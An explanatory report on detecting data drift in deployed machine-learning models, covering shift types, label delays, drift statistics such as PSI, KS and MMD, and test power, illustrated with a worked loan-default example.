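# Data drift as a warning that a deployed model's assumptions no longer hold: what drift statistics can and cannot show

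## What does a model assume about its data, and what is drift?

Data drift is a change in the distribution of a machine-learning model's inputs relative to its training data. For example, if a bank trained a credit model on salaried employees, its data drifts when freelancers start applying for loans. The model's output doesn't reveal the problem, because predictions for freelancers arrive in the same format and as quickly as predictions for anyone else. Operators therefore compute statistics that measure how far recent inputs are from the training data, and they treat a large value as a warning that one of the developers' assumptions no longer holds. How useful the warning is depends on what the developers assumed and how much of that can be checked from the inputs.

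### From past examples to a measured accuracy

Developers fit a predictive model to past examples. Each example pairs some inputs X (an applicant's income, debts and years in the job) with a label Y, the true outcome that the model tries to predict (repaid or defaulted). Fitting means adjusting the model f until its predictions match the labels well on average. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an open textbook, puts this as minimising the empirical risk, the average loss over n training examples:

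(1/n) × [ l(f(x₁), y₁) + … + l(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Here l is a penalty for a bad prediction. If it equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the error rate. Developers care about the risk, which is the same average taken over the whole population, with each case weighted by its probability p(x, y). Nobody has data on the whole population, so developers estimate the risk from a sample. Because a model can fit the quirks of its training examples, they hold back some labelled examples and measure the error on those.

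The held-out error is a fair estimate of the risk under p, the distribution that produced the examples. If next year's cases come from another distribution q, the true error is an average weighted by q, and the old figure no longer estimates it. The two may be close, but the measurement doesn't guarantee it. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes the classical machine learning setup as one where the distribution is the same at training, testing and application. Randomly splitting the old data makes the training and testing distributions match, but developers can only assume that the distribution at application matches too.

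### Four kinds of change

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

For a lender, P(X) describes how common each kind of applicant is, and P(Y|X) describes how likely an applicant of that kind is to default. The joint distribution P(X, Y) can also be written as P(Y) × P(X|Y), where P(Y) describes how common defaults are and P(X|Y) describes how common each kind of applicant is among defaulters and among repayers.

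Data drift is any change in P(X), whatever happens to the other factor. A traffic camera's lens wears, and its pictures slowly blur.

When P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same, the data drift is called covariate shift, because statisticians call an input a covariate. The textbook's example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still labeled a cat, but the training data contained no cartoons.

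Label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of each outcome, while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives seasonal flu as an example. More patients have flu in winter, but their symptoms are the same as at other times of year.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), or how outcomes depend on inputs. For example, if a model judges from a photograph whether a jacket is fashionable, the right answer can change over ten years even though the jacket looks the same.

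These definitions overlap. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have flu in October and 20% in January, and 80% of flu patients have a fever, compared with 10% of other patients. The share of patients with a fever rises from 13.5% to 24%, so the label shift has produced data drift. The probability that a patient with a fever has flu rises from about 30% to 67%, so P(Y|X) has changed too. More generally, *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) points out that a change in any one of the four distributions forces a change in at least one other.

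Real cases often mix the two kinds of drift, and it can be hard to tell which is present. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, in which a model that rates people by income slowly fails. That is right if only wages rise. If prices rise too, a salary of 40,000 covers less than it did, so the chance of default at that salary goes up and the case is also concept drift. A model can also cause both kinds of drift itself. In the textbook's hypothetical example, a lender's model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, all applicants wear Oxfords, which changes both the inputs and what the shoes indicate about repayment.

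Researchers define these terms differently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the definitions in use and found one paper that defined "covariate shift" as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of the usual meaning. They proposed "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution and "prior probability shift" for what this report calls label shift. For problems where the inputs determine the outcome, their "concept shift" also requires that P(X) stay fixed, and Dolin and colleagues put the same condition on concept drift. Bayram and colleagues use "real concept drift" whether or not P(X) changes. Hinder and colleagues use "concept drift" for every change in the data-generating distribution, a usage that *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes as general in research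 on data streams. Official guidance can also be inconsistent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in a document issued jointly with the American NSA and other security agencies, defines data drift as a change in the input data but lists a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs among its causes. Anyone reading about "drift" in a paper or a vendor's manual therefore has to check which distribution the writer means.

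### What developers take for granted at training time

"The distribution stays the same" is a compact way of stating several assumptions, which can fail separately.

One assumption concerns who is in the population. International bank capital rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) require a bank to show that the data behind a credit model represent its actual borrowers. The textbook describes a start-up whose data did not represent its intended patients. It was developing a blood test for a disease of older men, but had trouble getting blood from healthy older men, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, but would have been of little use on real patients.

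Developers also assume that the relationship between inputs and outcomes will stay the same. In credit scoring, according to the 2021 paper, this assumption usually fails because of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. An applicant with a given income and debt then poses a different risk than an applicant with the same income and debt did a year earlier.

A model also assumes that its features are recorded the same way as they were in the training data. The Australian guidance gives the example of an upstream system that switches a data element from miles to kilometres. A commute of 10 miles then enters the model as 16, and the model treats it as 16 miles. The monitor will register data drift even though the commutes themselves have not changed, and the remedy is to repair the pipeline.

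The meaning of a label can change, though people rarely consider this. For example, the *Capital Requirements* part of a banking regulation in the UK's statute database counts a borrower as in default when a material payment is more than 90 days overdue, or when the bank judges full repayment unlikely. It lets authorities substitute 180 days for certain loans, such as those secured on homes. Moving from 90 days to 180 would lower the recorded default rate even if no borrower behaved differently. Changing the diagnostic criteria for a mental illness can similarly change its recorded rate without any change in patients.

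### Two comparisons, and the wait for labels

The reference data are either the original training set or held-out examples from the same period. Operators can compare two different things with them.

The live comparison uses the inputs now reaching the model, grouped into a current window such as a day's or a month's applications. These inputs are available immediately but have no labels. In the labelled comparison, developers compare the original training set with new training data they have collected to refit the model. Each case includes its outcome, so they can examine P(Y) and P(Y|X) as well as P(X).

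Software manuals define "drift" in different ways. The guide to TensorFlow Data Validation, a Google tool for checking data, uses "skew" for a difference between training data and live ("serving") data, and "drift" for a difference between consecutive batches, such as successive days of training data. The documentation for Google Cloud's BigQuery database uses "drift" for a difference between two sets of live data. Comparing each batch with the one before it can miss a gradual change that a comparison with a fixed reference would show. For example, a share that rises by half a percentage point a month barely changes from one month to the next, but rises by twelve points over two years.

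The labelled comparison would be the obvious one to rely on if labels came promptly, but in lending they cannot. A default becomes official only after months of missed payments, and confirming that a loan is good takes even longer. For loans to companies, banks and governments, the BIS rules define the probability of default over one year, so a lender has to wait the full year to learn that a borrower did not default. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. In fraud, customers have to notice a false charge before anyone can label it, and the same paper gives a delay of 30 to 180 days for disputes, chargebacks (forced refunds of card payments) and investigations.

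In medicine, the outcome a model predicts may not have happened yet. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between decision and label the "blind period" and notes that it can last years in clinical settings. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) uses the example of a mental-health model that predicts whether a patient will seek treatment. The simulated monitor raised an alarm when precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, fell by more than 5% from its baseline. With instant labels, the alarm came soon after the decline began. With labels a week late, it lagged by several steps, and with labels a month late, it never came within the simulation. The last result follows largely from the simulation's length, since a month equalled 18 of its 20 steps, but the same problem arises in practice whenever harm builds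 up faster than outcomes arrive.

Labels also cover only some cases. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that evaluating only the cases with known outcomes can therefore be biased. Delays in learning outcomes make the selection worse. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the share of loans labelled as defaults in one dataset rose from 15.6% in 2013 to 23.3% in 2016. The dataset keeps only loans whose outcome was settled by a cut-off date. A loan that fails can settle early, while one that goes well may run to the end of its term, so recent years could contain too many failures. Without the loans' terms and the cut-off date, the analysts could not determine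 whether the borrowers had changed, the selection had changed, or both.

### A loan model in three bands

An invented loan-default model, simple enough to work out by hand, illustrates these quantities. It uses the application form to predict whether a borrower will default within a year. The lender sorts applicants into three bands by the share of their income that already goes to debt: low in band A, moderate in band B, and high in band C. The reference data are as follows.

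| Band | Share of applicants | Model's error rate | Wrong predictions per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 25 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 30 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 40 |
| All | 100% | 9.5% | 95 |

The overall error rate is the average of the bands' error rates, weighted by each band's share of applicants: 0.50 × 5% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.20 × 20% = 9.5%. Band C contains 20% of the applicants but accounts for more than 40% of the errors.

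The shares are a coarse version of P(X), and the lender can read them off the forms on the day they arrive. The error rates depend on who actually defaults, so the lender won't know this year's values until next year at the earliest. The lender can rely on the 9.5% figure only if both columns are still accurate.

### The vocabulary of tests

Suppose 100 people apply in one week, and 44 fall into band A, 33 into B and 23 into C. Based on the reference shares, we would expect 50, 30 and 20. The difference could mean that the population has changed, or it could be the ordinary random variation of a small sample.

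A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. It starts from the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For the week above, a standard test that treats the reference shares as exact gives a p-value of about 0.48. Almost half of all weeks would look at least this uneven with no change in the population, so the lender has no reason for alarm. People often misread the p-value as the probability that nothing has changed.

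To decide whether to raise an alarm, an operator picks a threshold, commonly 0.05, and raises one when the p-value falls below it. When the tested distribution has not changed, a single test at this threshold raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a given size. A test with 30% power misses seven in ten such changes, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the population is the same.

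The operator's choice of null hypothesis matters as much as the threshold. Dolin and colleagues want monitors to distinguish between two. The first is that the data have the same distribution now as at deployment. The second is that the model's performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which users set in advance according to what would matter to patients. A change that lowers performance by more than τ is a harmful shift. If the lender's mix of applicants has changed but the model predicts as well as ever, an alarm about the mix is statistically correct, even if the staff who have to investigate it would call it a false alarm. Dolin and colleagues also cite a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US regulator.

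## How do drift statistics compare current data with the training data?

Because a drift statistic reduces the difference between two datasets to a single number, each statistic misses some kinds of change. The simplest ones compare one feature at a time and can be calculated by hand for the lender's three bands. Suppose the share of applicants in band A has fallen from 50% to 40%, band B has stayed at 30%, and band C has risen from 20% to 30%.

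### The population stability index

Banks rely mostly on the population stability index (PSI), which Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, describe as the most widely used measure of population change in credit risk. The analyst sorts a feature's values into bins and finds each bin's share of the reference data, r, and of the current window, c. PSI is the sum of one term per bin:

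PSI = Σ (c − r) × ln(c / r)

| Band | Reference share r | Current share c | c − r | ln(c / r) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and changes in different bins cannot cancel out. The shares in bands A and C both changed by ten percentage points, but C contributes almost twice as much because its share grew by half, while A's shrank by only a fifth. PSI is zero when the shares are identical, and it has no upper limit.

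Because relative change counts, a tiny bin can have a large effect. If a bin grows from 0.1% to 2% of applicants, PSI is about 0.057, nearly as much as when a tenth of all applicants moved from band A to band C. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one such bin can dominate the total and set off a false alarm. PSI becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two datasets, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in a review of stability measures for credit scoring. Potgieter and colleagues' version of the formula skips bins that are empty in the current window, which keeps the result finite but also drops the term for any group that has disappeared.

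The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing both sets of shares with their average. It never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. For small changes it is about an eighth of PSI (0.0078 in the loan example), so an operator who switches between them needs new thresholds.

PSI also does not detect changes within a bin. If band C applicants used to owe about 45% of their income and now owe about 70%, they are all still in band C and PSI does not change. Merging bins can lower PSI but never raise it. If the lender had merged bands B and C, the shares would have gone from 50/50 to 40/60 and PSI would have been 0.041 instead of 0.063. The value therefore depends partly on how the analyst drew the bins.

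### The chi-squared test

The chi-squared test works with counts. For each bin the analyst takes the observed count O and the count E to expect if nothing has changed, and computes:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The chi-squared test gives the p-value of 0.48 for the lender's week with 44, 33 and 23 applicants. The expected counts are 50, 30 and 20, so the three terms are 0.72, 0.30 and 0.45, which add up to 1.47. For a week with 40, 30 and 30 applicants, the terms are 2, 0 and 5, which add up to 7, and the p-value falls to 0.03. The p-values come from the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins.

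This calculation treats the reference shares as exact. If they come from a sample, they also have random error, which the two-sample version of the test allows for by estimating E from both samples together. Suppose the lender's reference data also covered only 100 applicants. The pooled shares are then 45%, 30% and 25%, χ² drops to 3.1, and the p-value rises to 0.21, so the shift that was significant against fixed shares now counts as ordinary variation. Potgieter and colleagues still prefer to treat the reference as fixed, because a bank's old and current samples often overlap or depend on each other, and the standard two-sample test assumes that they are independent. Sampling error in the reference data hardly matters when the data cover several hundred thousand applicants.

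The chi-squared test suits features with no natural order, such as the channel through which a customer applied. When a feature does have an order, neither the test nor PSI uses it. For example, if income is divided into ten bins with equal shares of applicants, both statistics have the same value whether 5% of applicants move from the lowest bin to the second lowest or to the highest.

Bins with very few cases make the p-value unreliable. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, recommend an expected count of at least five per bin, or ten when the distribution is skewed. They report that credit analysts typically use 10 to 20 bins, and they advise repeating the calculation with different numbers of bins to see whether the conclusion holds.

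### Where the 0.1 and 0.25 marks come from

Operators usually treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model above 0.25, so the lender's PSI of 0.063 requires no action by this convention. Potgieter and colleagues trace these thresholds to Lewis, who coined the name "population stability index" in 1994 and used the thresholds in an example. Lewis did not derive them from a hypothesis test, a given size of population change or the random variation of samples. Yurdakul likewise found in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018) that practitioners apply them without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss changes. The thresholds also vary between fields. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, classes a value above 0.2 as a significant change.

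When the distribution has not changed and the reference shares are fixed, PSI multiplied by the number of current cases, n, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. For three bins, a test at the 5% level therefore has a threshold of about 6/n, which is 0.060 for 100 applicants and 0.006 for 1,000. The lender's PSI of 0.063 exceeds both, although it counts as stable under the convention.

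With few cases and many bins, the convention instead produces false alarms. Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 borrowers spread over ten equal categories, with no change in the population. PSI still reached 0.25, the level at which a bank would consider rebuilding its model, in 24% of the simulated datasets. With 500 borrowers, this almost never happened.

They also object that the 0.25 threshold misses real changes in large samples. With 500 borrowers and a true population value of 0.1, PSI almost never reached the threshold. This objection is weaker, because a large sample should give a value close to 0.1, and whether a true value of 0.1 justifies a rebuild is a business decision that sampling theory cannot settle.

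A threshold that depends on sample size is easy to compute. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a method that works for PSI and most similar measures:

1. Draw as many artificial applicants as there are in the current window, using the reference shares.
2. Compute the statistic for this artificial window.
3. Repeat many times and sort the results.
4. Use the value that only 5% of the results exceed as the threshold.

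This controls false alarms, but in a large portfolio it still flags changes too small to matter. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, the share of men among 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%, and a test gives a p-value of 0.0015. They therefore propose measures of the size of a change that do not depend on the number of cases. One is the overlap, which takes the smaller of the training and current shares in each bin and adds them up. For the lender, this is 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%. Another is a weighted effect size, for which they suggest a threshold of 0.1. The lender's shift scores 0.15, which is of practical importance by their rule but negligible by Lewis's, and neither rule is based on a measured loss of accuracy.

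Potgieter and colleagues suggest first choosing a tolerance, for example that no category's share may move by more than five percentage points, and then testing whether the population has moved further than that. Choosing the tolerance still takes judgment, but a manager can discuss a change in percentage points more easily than a PSI of 0.1.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test is for numerical features and needs no bins. For every value z, the analyst finds the share of reference cases at or below z and the share of current cases at or below z. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two:

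D = max over z of | F_ref(z) − F_cur(z) |

In the loan example, 50% of reference applicants are in band A and 80% are in band A or B. The current figures are 40% and 70%, so D is 0.10. If the band shares had not changed but debts in band C had risen from about 45% to about 70% of income, a fifth of current applicants would owe more than 60% of their income, compared with none in the reference data. D calculated from the exact debts would be about 0.20, while PSI calculated from the bands would be zero.

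For continuous data, the distribution of D when nothing has changed is the same for every feature, so the same table of thresholds works for incomes and ages. But the thresholds depend on the reference shares when the data is binned. The test also requires values that can be ordered. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of applications made at a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call, which have no order, so "at or below" has no meaning for them.

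The KS test is weak at the extremes of a distribution, where both cumulative shares are close to 0% or 100%. If the share of applicants asking for very large loans triples from 1% to 3%, the gap is only two percentage points. With 1,000 cases in each dataset, the test needs a gap of about six points to reach significance at the 5% level. When rare cases matter most, Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson-Darling test, which gives more weight to the extremes. DataEval, a current monitoring library, also offers the Cramér-von Mises test, according to its manual page *Drift*. This test adds up squared gaps over the whole range, so a modest gap across most incomes counts for more than a gap of the same size at one point.

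### Changes that single-feature tests miss

DataEval applies the KS and Cramér-von Mises tests to each feature separately and then combines the p-values, with a correction for the number of tests. Separate tests miss any change in how features occur together. Suppose a lender records only whether an applicant's income and debt are high or low:

| Combination | Reference share | Current share |
|---|---|---|
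| High income, high debt | 40% | 10% |
| High income, low debt | 10% | 40% |
| Low income, high debt | 10% | 40% |
| Low income, low debt | 40% | 10% |

In both periods, half of the applicants have a high income and half have high debt, so PSI, chi-squared and KS are zero for each feature. But the group with low incomes and high debts, which should worry a lender most, has quadrupled. Hinder and colleagues note that drift can consist entirely of changed correlations, which people can hardly notice without software.

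With two yes-or-no features, the lender could treat the four combinations as bins. This soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because twenty such features have more than a million combinations, so nearly all of the bins would be empty.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases, with all their features at once. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two cases are. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the squared MMD as:

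MMD² = average k(two reference cases) + average k(two current cases) − 2 × average k(one reference case, one current case)

If the two populations are the same, a reference case is on average as similar to a current case as it is to another reference case, and the expression is zero. For the loan example, we can use a crude kernel k that is 1 if two applicants are in the same band and 0 otherwise. Two reference applicants share a band with probability 0.38, two current applicants with probability 0.34, and a reference and a current applicant with probability 0.35. MMD² is 0.38 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.02. MMD² is 0.36 when the same kernel is applied to the four combinations of income and debt, so MMD detects the change that the single-feature tests missed.

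Analysts usually choose a Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ), which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as cases get further apart, at a rate set by σ. The features need comparable scales. Otherwise, differences in income, measured in tens of thousands, will outweigh differences in years in the job.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) gets its name from an equivalent definition. It is the largest difference between a function's average over one sample and its average over the other, among smooth functions determined by the kernel. The KS statistic can be defined the same way, using functions that equal 1 up to some value z and 0 beyond it. The function that gives MMD its largest difference, called the "witness function", also shows where one population is denser than the other.

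An MMD of 0.02 means little in itself, because its size depends on the kernel and the data. A permutation test converts it into a p-value:

1. Compute MMD for the actual reference and current cases.
2. Pool all the cases, shuffle them, and divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute MMD for the shuffled groups, and repeat this many times.
4. Take the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the actual one.

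If nothing has changed, it doesn't matter which cases are labeled "current", so the actual MMD should be typical of the values obtained by shuffling the labels. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles give an MMD at least as large as the actual one, the p-value is about 0.01. The method needs no formula for the distribution of MMD, but it assumes that the cases are interchangeable when there is no drift. Repeated records from the same customer would violate that assumption.

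The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. Gretton and colleagues mention a polynomial kernel of degree two, with which MMD is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has many more extreme values. With unlimited data, the Gaussian kernel can detect any difference between distributions. With limited data, however, a σ that is far too small makes every case dissimilar to every other, and one that is far too large makes them all look alike. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) set σ to the median distance between cases for their experiments on image data. Computing time also limits the use of MMD, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of cases. Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 current images for this reason. Gretton and colleagues also provide a faster version, but it needs more data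 for the same power.

### The domain classifier

A domain classifier is a second model, separate from the deployed one, that an analyst trains to distinguish old data from new. If it succeeds on cases that it has not seen before, the two datasets differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of reference and current cases, and label them 0 and 1.
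2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Calculate how likely an accuracy at least that high would be from guessing.

Without drift, the classifier has a 50% chance of getting each test case right. If it gets 224 of 400 right, or 56%, that is good evidence of drift, because chance alone would produce a score at least that high only about 1% of the time. This method doesn't require true outcomes, since the labels only record which dataset each case came from.

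Accuracy is easier to interpret than MMD, but a figure close to 50% can be misleading, because an accuracy of 55% can mean that a tenth of the population has changed. In the loan example, the best possible rule is to guess "current" for band C and "reference" for band A, and to toss a coin for band B. This rule is right 55% of the time. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) states that the best attainable accuracy is 0.5 plus half the total variation distance. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. It is 0.10 for the lender, so the best accuracy is 0.5 + 0.10/2 = 0.55.

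The method detects only differences that the classifier learns. In the example with income and debt, the best rule is right 80% of the time. A logistic regression that only adds an effect of income to an effect of debt would estimate both effects at about zero and give every case a probability of about one half. A more flexible classifier can learn the combination, but it needs more training cases, which leaves fewer for the test. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that a neural network trained on few samples could have an accuracy of 50% even when the distributions differed. A field such as the application date causes the opposite problem, because it separates old cases from new ones perfectly and produces a useless accuracy of 100%.

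Counting only the classifier's right and wrong answers also discards its confidence in each one. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) shows that comparing the classifier's average score on the two datasets keeps this information and is equivalent to MMD with a kernel built from the classifier. With ordinary MMD, the analyst chooses the kernel, which measures similarity, in advance, whereas a domain classifier learns from part of the data which differences to measure.

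An advantage of the classifier is that staff investigating an alarm can look at the cases it most confidently assigned to the current window, or the features it relied on most, to get an idea of what changed.

### Why images and text need a shorter representation

A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each of which means little alone. If the camera turns slightly, nearly every pixel changes while the scene stays the same. Distances between such long lists are also poor measures of similarity, and kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Analysts therefore convert each image into a short list of numbers first and test that. For text, an embedding model similarly turns each document into a few hundred numbers that roughly represent its content.

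Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of shortening images. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of objects. They added noise to some of the test images, rotated or shifted others, or removed part of a class, and then checked which combinations of representation and test detected the change. The representations included:

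- **Principal component analysis**, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. Thirty-two components retained about 80% of the variation in CIFAR-10.
- **Random projections**, which mix the pixels using random weights and are cheap to compute.
- **Autoencoders**, neural networks that compress an image and try to reconstruct it. The compressed version serves as the representation.
- **The outputs of an image classifier**, one score for each class.

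MMD worked best on the compressed images from autoencoders and did poorly on raw pixels. Separate KS tests on each number in the short list did about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers because their correction for multiple tests was so strict. This result is consistent with the income and debt example, because each number already combines many pixels, so a change in how pixels vary together can appear in a single number.

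Any reduction maps many different images to the same short list of numbers, so a drift test can't detect a change that only replaces images with others that map to the same list. Rabanser and colleagues speculate that such a change is very unlikely unless an adversary arranges it. That seems right for large disturbances such as heavy noise, but less certain for small local ones. A scratch on a lens, for example, may mainly affect the 20% of the variation that the principal components leave out.

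### Black box shift detection

A deployed classifier's predictions already provide a short representation of its inputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) introduced black box shift detection, which tests whether the distribution of those predictions has changed. They call it "black box" because it requires only the model's outputs. Their example is a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of chest X-rays for several months and then 5% in January. Because the model is the same, the increase must come from a change in the X-rays.

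Under label shift, the predictions reveal more than that. For a disease, the share of patients that the model flags is:

share flagged = P(flagged | sick) × share sick + P(flagged | well) × share well

Developers can measure the two probabilities on old labelled data, and under label shift they stay the same. Suppose the model in the earlier flu example flags every patient with a fever, which means 80% of flu patients and 10% of the others. Between October and January, the share flagged rises from 13.5% to 24%. The clinic can solve the equation for the share with flu in January without labelling any of that month's patients. The result is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%, which is the true figure.

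Lipton and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the distribution of outcomes does. This holds even for an inaccurate model, provided that the old data include every outcome that now occurs and that the model's confusion matrix, the table of how often it predicts each class for each true class, is invertible. With two classes, invertible means that the model flags sick and well patients at different rates. If the model relied on fever and fever were equally common in both groups, the share flagged would stay the same however far the flu spread.

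The estimate of 20% depends entirely on the assumption of label shift. Suppose flu stays at 5% and another virus raises the share of other patients with a fever from 10% to 21%. The model again flags about 24%, and the equation again gives 20% flu. The alarm correctly signals that the inputs have changed, but the estimate is four times the true share.

When used only to detect that data has changed, the method also works beyond label shift. It was the best method overall in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, even though many of the changes they simulated were not label shifts. Running a KS test on each class's score worked better at every sample size than running a chi-squared test on the final predicted classes. One reason is that predictions for many images can become less certain, which changes the scores, without the predicted classes changing.

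Monitoring predictions also misses changes that the model does not respond to. If applicants' ages change but the lender's model does not use age, its outputs remain the same. Changes can cancel each other out as well. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two features that shift at once, one raising the predicted risk of default and the other lowering it, so an analyst who watches only the average prediction concludes the population is stable. Comparing the full distribution of scores catches some of these cases, and testing the inputs separately catches more.

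### The choice of reference data

Drift results depend on the choice of reference data. The same window of current data can count as drifted against one reference and stable against another, and both results can be correct.

When the original training set is the reference, an alarm means that the model is receiving cases unlike those it learned from, but the difference may have existed before deployment. As Lipton and colleagues note, developers often train image classifiers on equal numbers of each class, although real classes are rarely equally common. A fraud model trained on a dataset that is half fraud would show drift on its first day of use. Rabanser and colleagues detected a subtler difference between the training and test images in MNIST, which were supposed to come from the same distribution. The domain classifier identified the sixes as a source of the difference, because they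 lean slightly further to the right in the training images. This did not reduce the model's accuracy, but a monitor that used the training images as its reference would have reported it as a change over time. Running the drift statistic on training and held-out data before deployment exposes such differences.

Training data are a particularly poor reference for methods that use the model's own outputs. A model tends to be more confident about examples it was trained on than about new ones, so its scores on live data will differ from its scores on the training set even if the population is the same. For this reason, DataEval recommends its test of model uncertainty especially when the reference set is separate from the training set. Rabanser and colleagues used the training images only to build their representations, and compared the altered images with held-out ones.

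Using held-out data from the training period avoids this problem. If the developers also measured the model's accuracy on these data, an alarm means that the current population differs from the one to which the published accuracy applies. The lender's model had a 9.5% error rate on that original population.

With last month's data as the reference, an alarm means that something changed recently, which helps in finding a broken data feed. But this comparison can miss gradual drift, because each month differs little from the one before. PSI makes this weakness worse because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the change. If the lender's ten-point move from band A to band C takes 20 months, PSI between consecutive months stays below 0.0002, while PSI against the original shares rises to 0.063, more than 300 times as much. A reference window that keeps its starting point and adds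 each new month has a milder version of the same problem, since the drifted cases gradually become part of the reference.

Seasons also complicate the choice of reference period. A clinic that compares January with October will get an alarm every winter, when flu returns. Comparing January with the previous January removes the expected seasonal change and leaves whatever is new this year. But the seasonal change it hides may matter, because a model trained only on autumn patients may handle winter patients badly every year.

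The length of the windows matters too, because each window combines all its cases. If the share of band C applicants is ten points too high in the first half of a month and ten points too low in the second, the monthly figure looks normal. Hinder and colleagues warn that a badly chosen split can hide drift in this way, although they cite theoretical work suggesting that such averaging is rarely a problem in practice. Shorter windows reduce the risk, but they contain fewer cases, so their statistics vary more by chance.

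## How much data does a test need before it notices a change?

Suppose the true share of applicants in the lender's band C has risen from 20% to 30%. The lender tests a single window of applications and treats the reference share of 20% as exact. If nothing had changed, the observed share among 100 applications would typically differ from 20% by about four percentage points, the standard error √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100). A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the difference is about twice that or more, which here means 28 or more applicants in band C, or 12 or fewer. If the true share is 30%, the test raises an alarm about 70% of the time. This probability, called the test's power, is only 43% with 50 applications and about 90% with 200.

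A test needs far more data to detect a small change than a large one. For 80% power, the lender needs about 140 applications to detect a rise from 20% to 30%, but about 3,200 to detect a rise to 22%. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so detecting a change one fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many. These figures are for a single test. A lender that tests every day risks a false alarm each time, which the next section covers.

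### The threshold of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

For the KS test, a short formula gives the gap that counts as significant at the 5% level. With n current cases and m reference cases, D must exceed approximately:

1.358 × √(1/n + 1/m)

| Cases in each dataset | Smallest significant gap D |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 |
| 500 | 0.086 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 |

The lender's shift produced a gap of 0.10. With about 370 cases on each side, the test's threshold is also 0.10. Even then, the test would detect the shift only a little more than half the time, because the observed gap varies around the true gap and often falls below the threshold.

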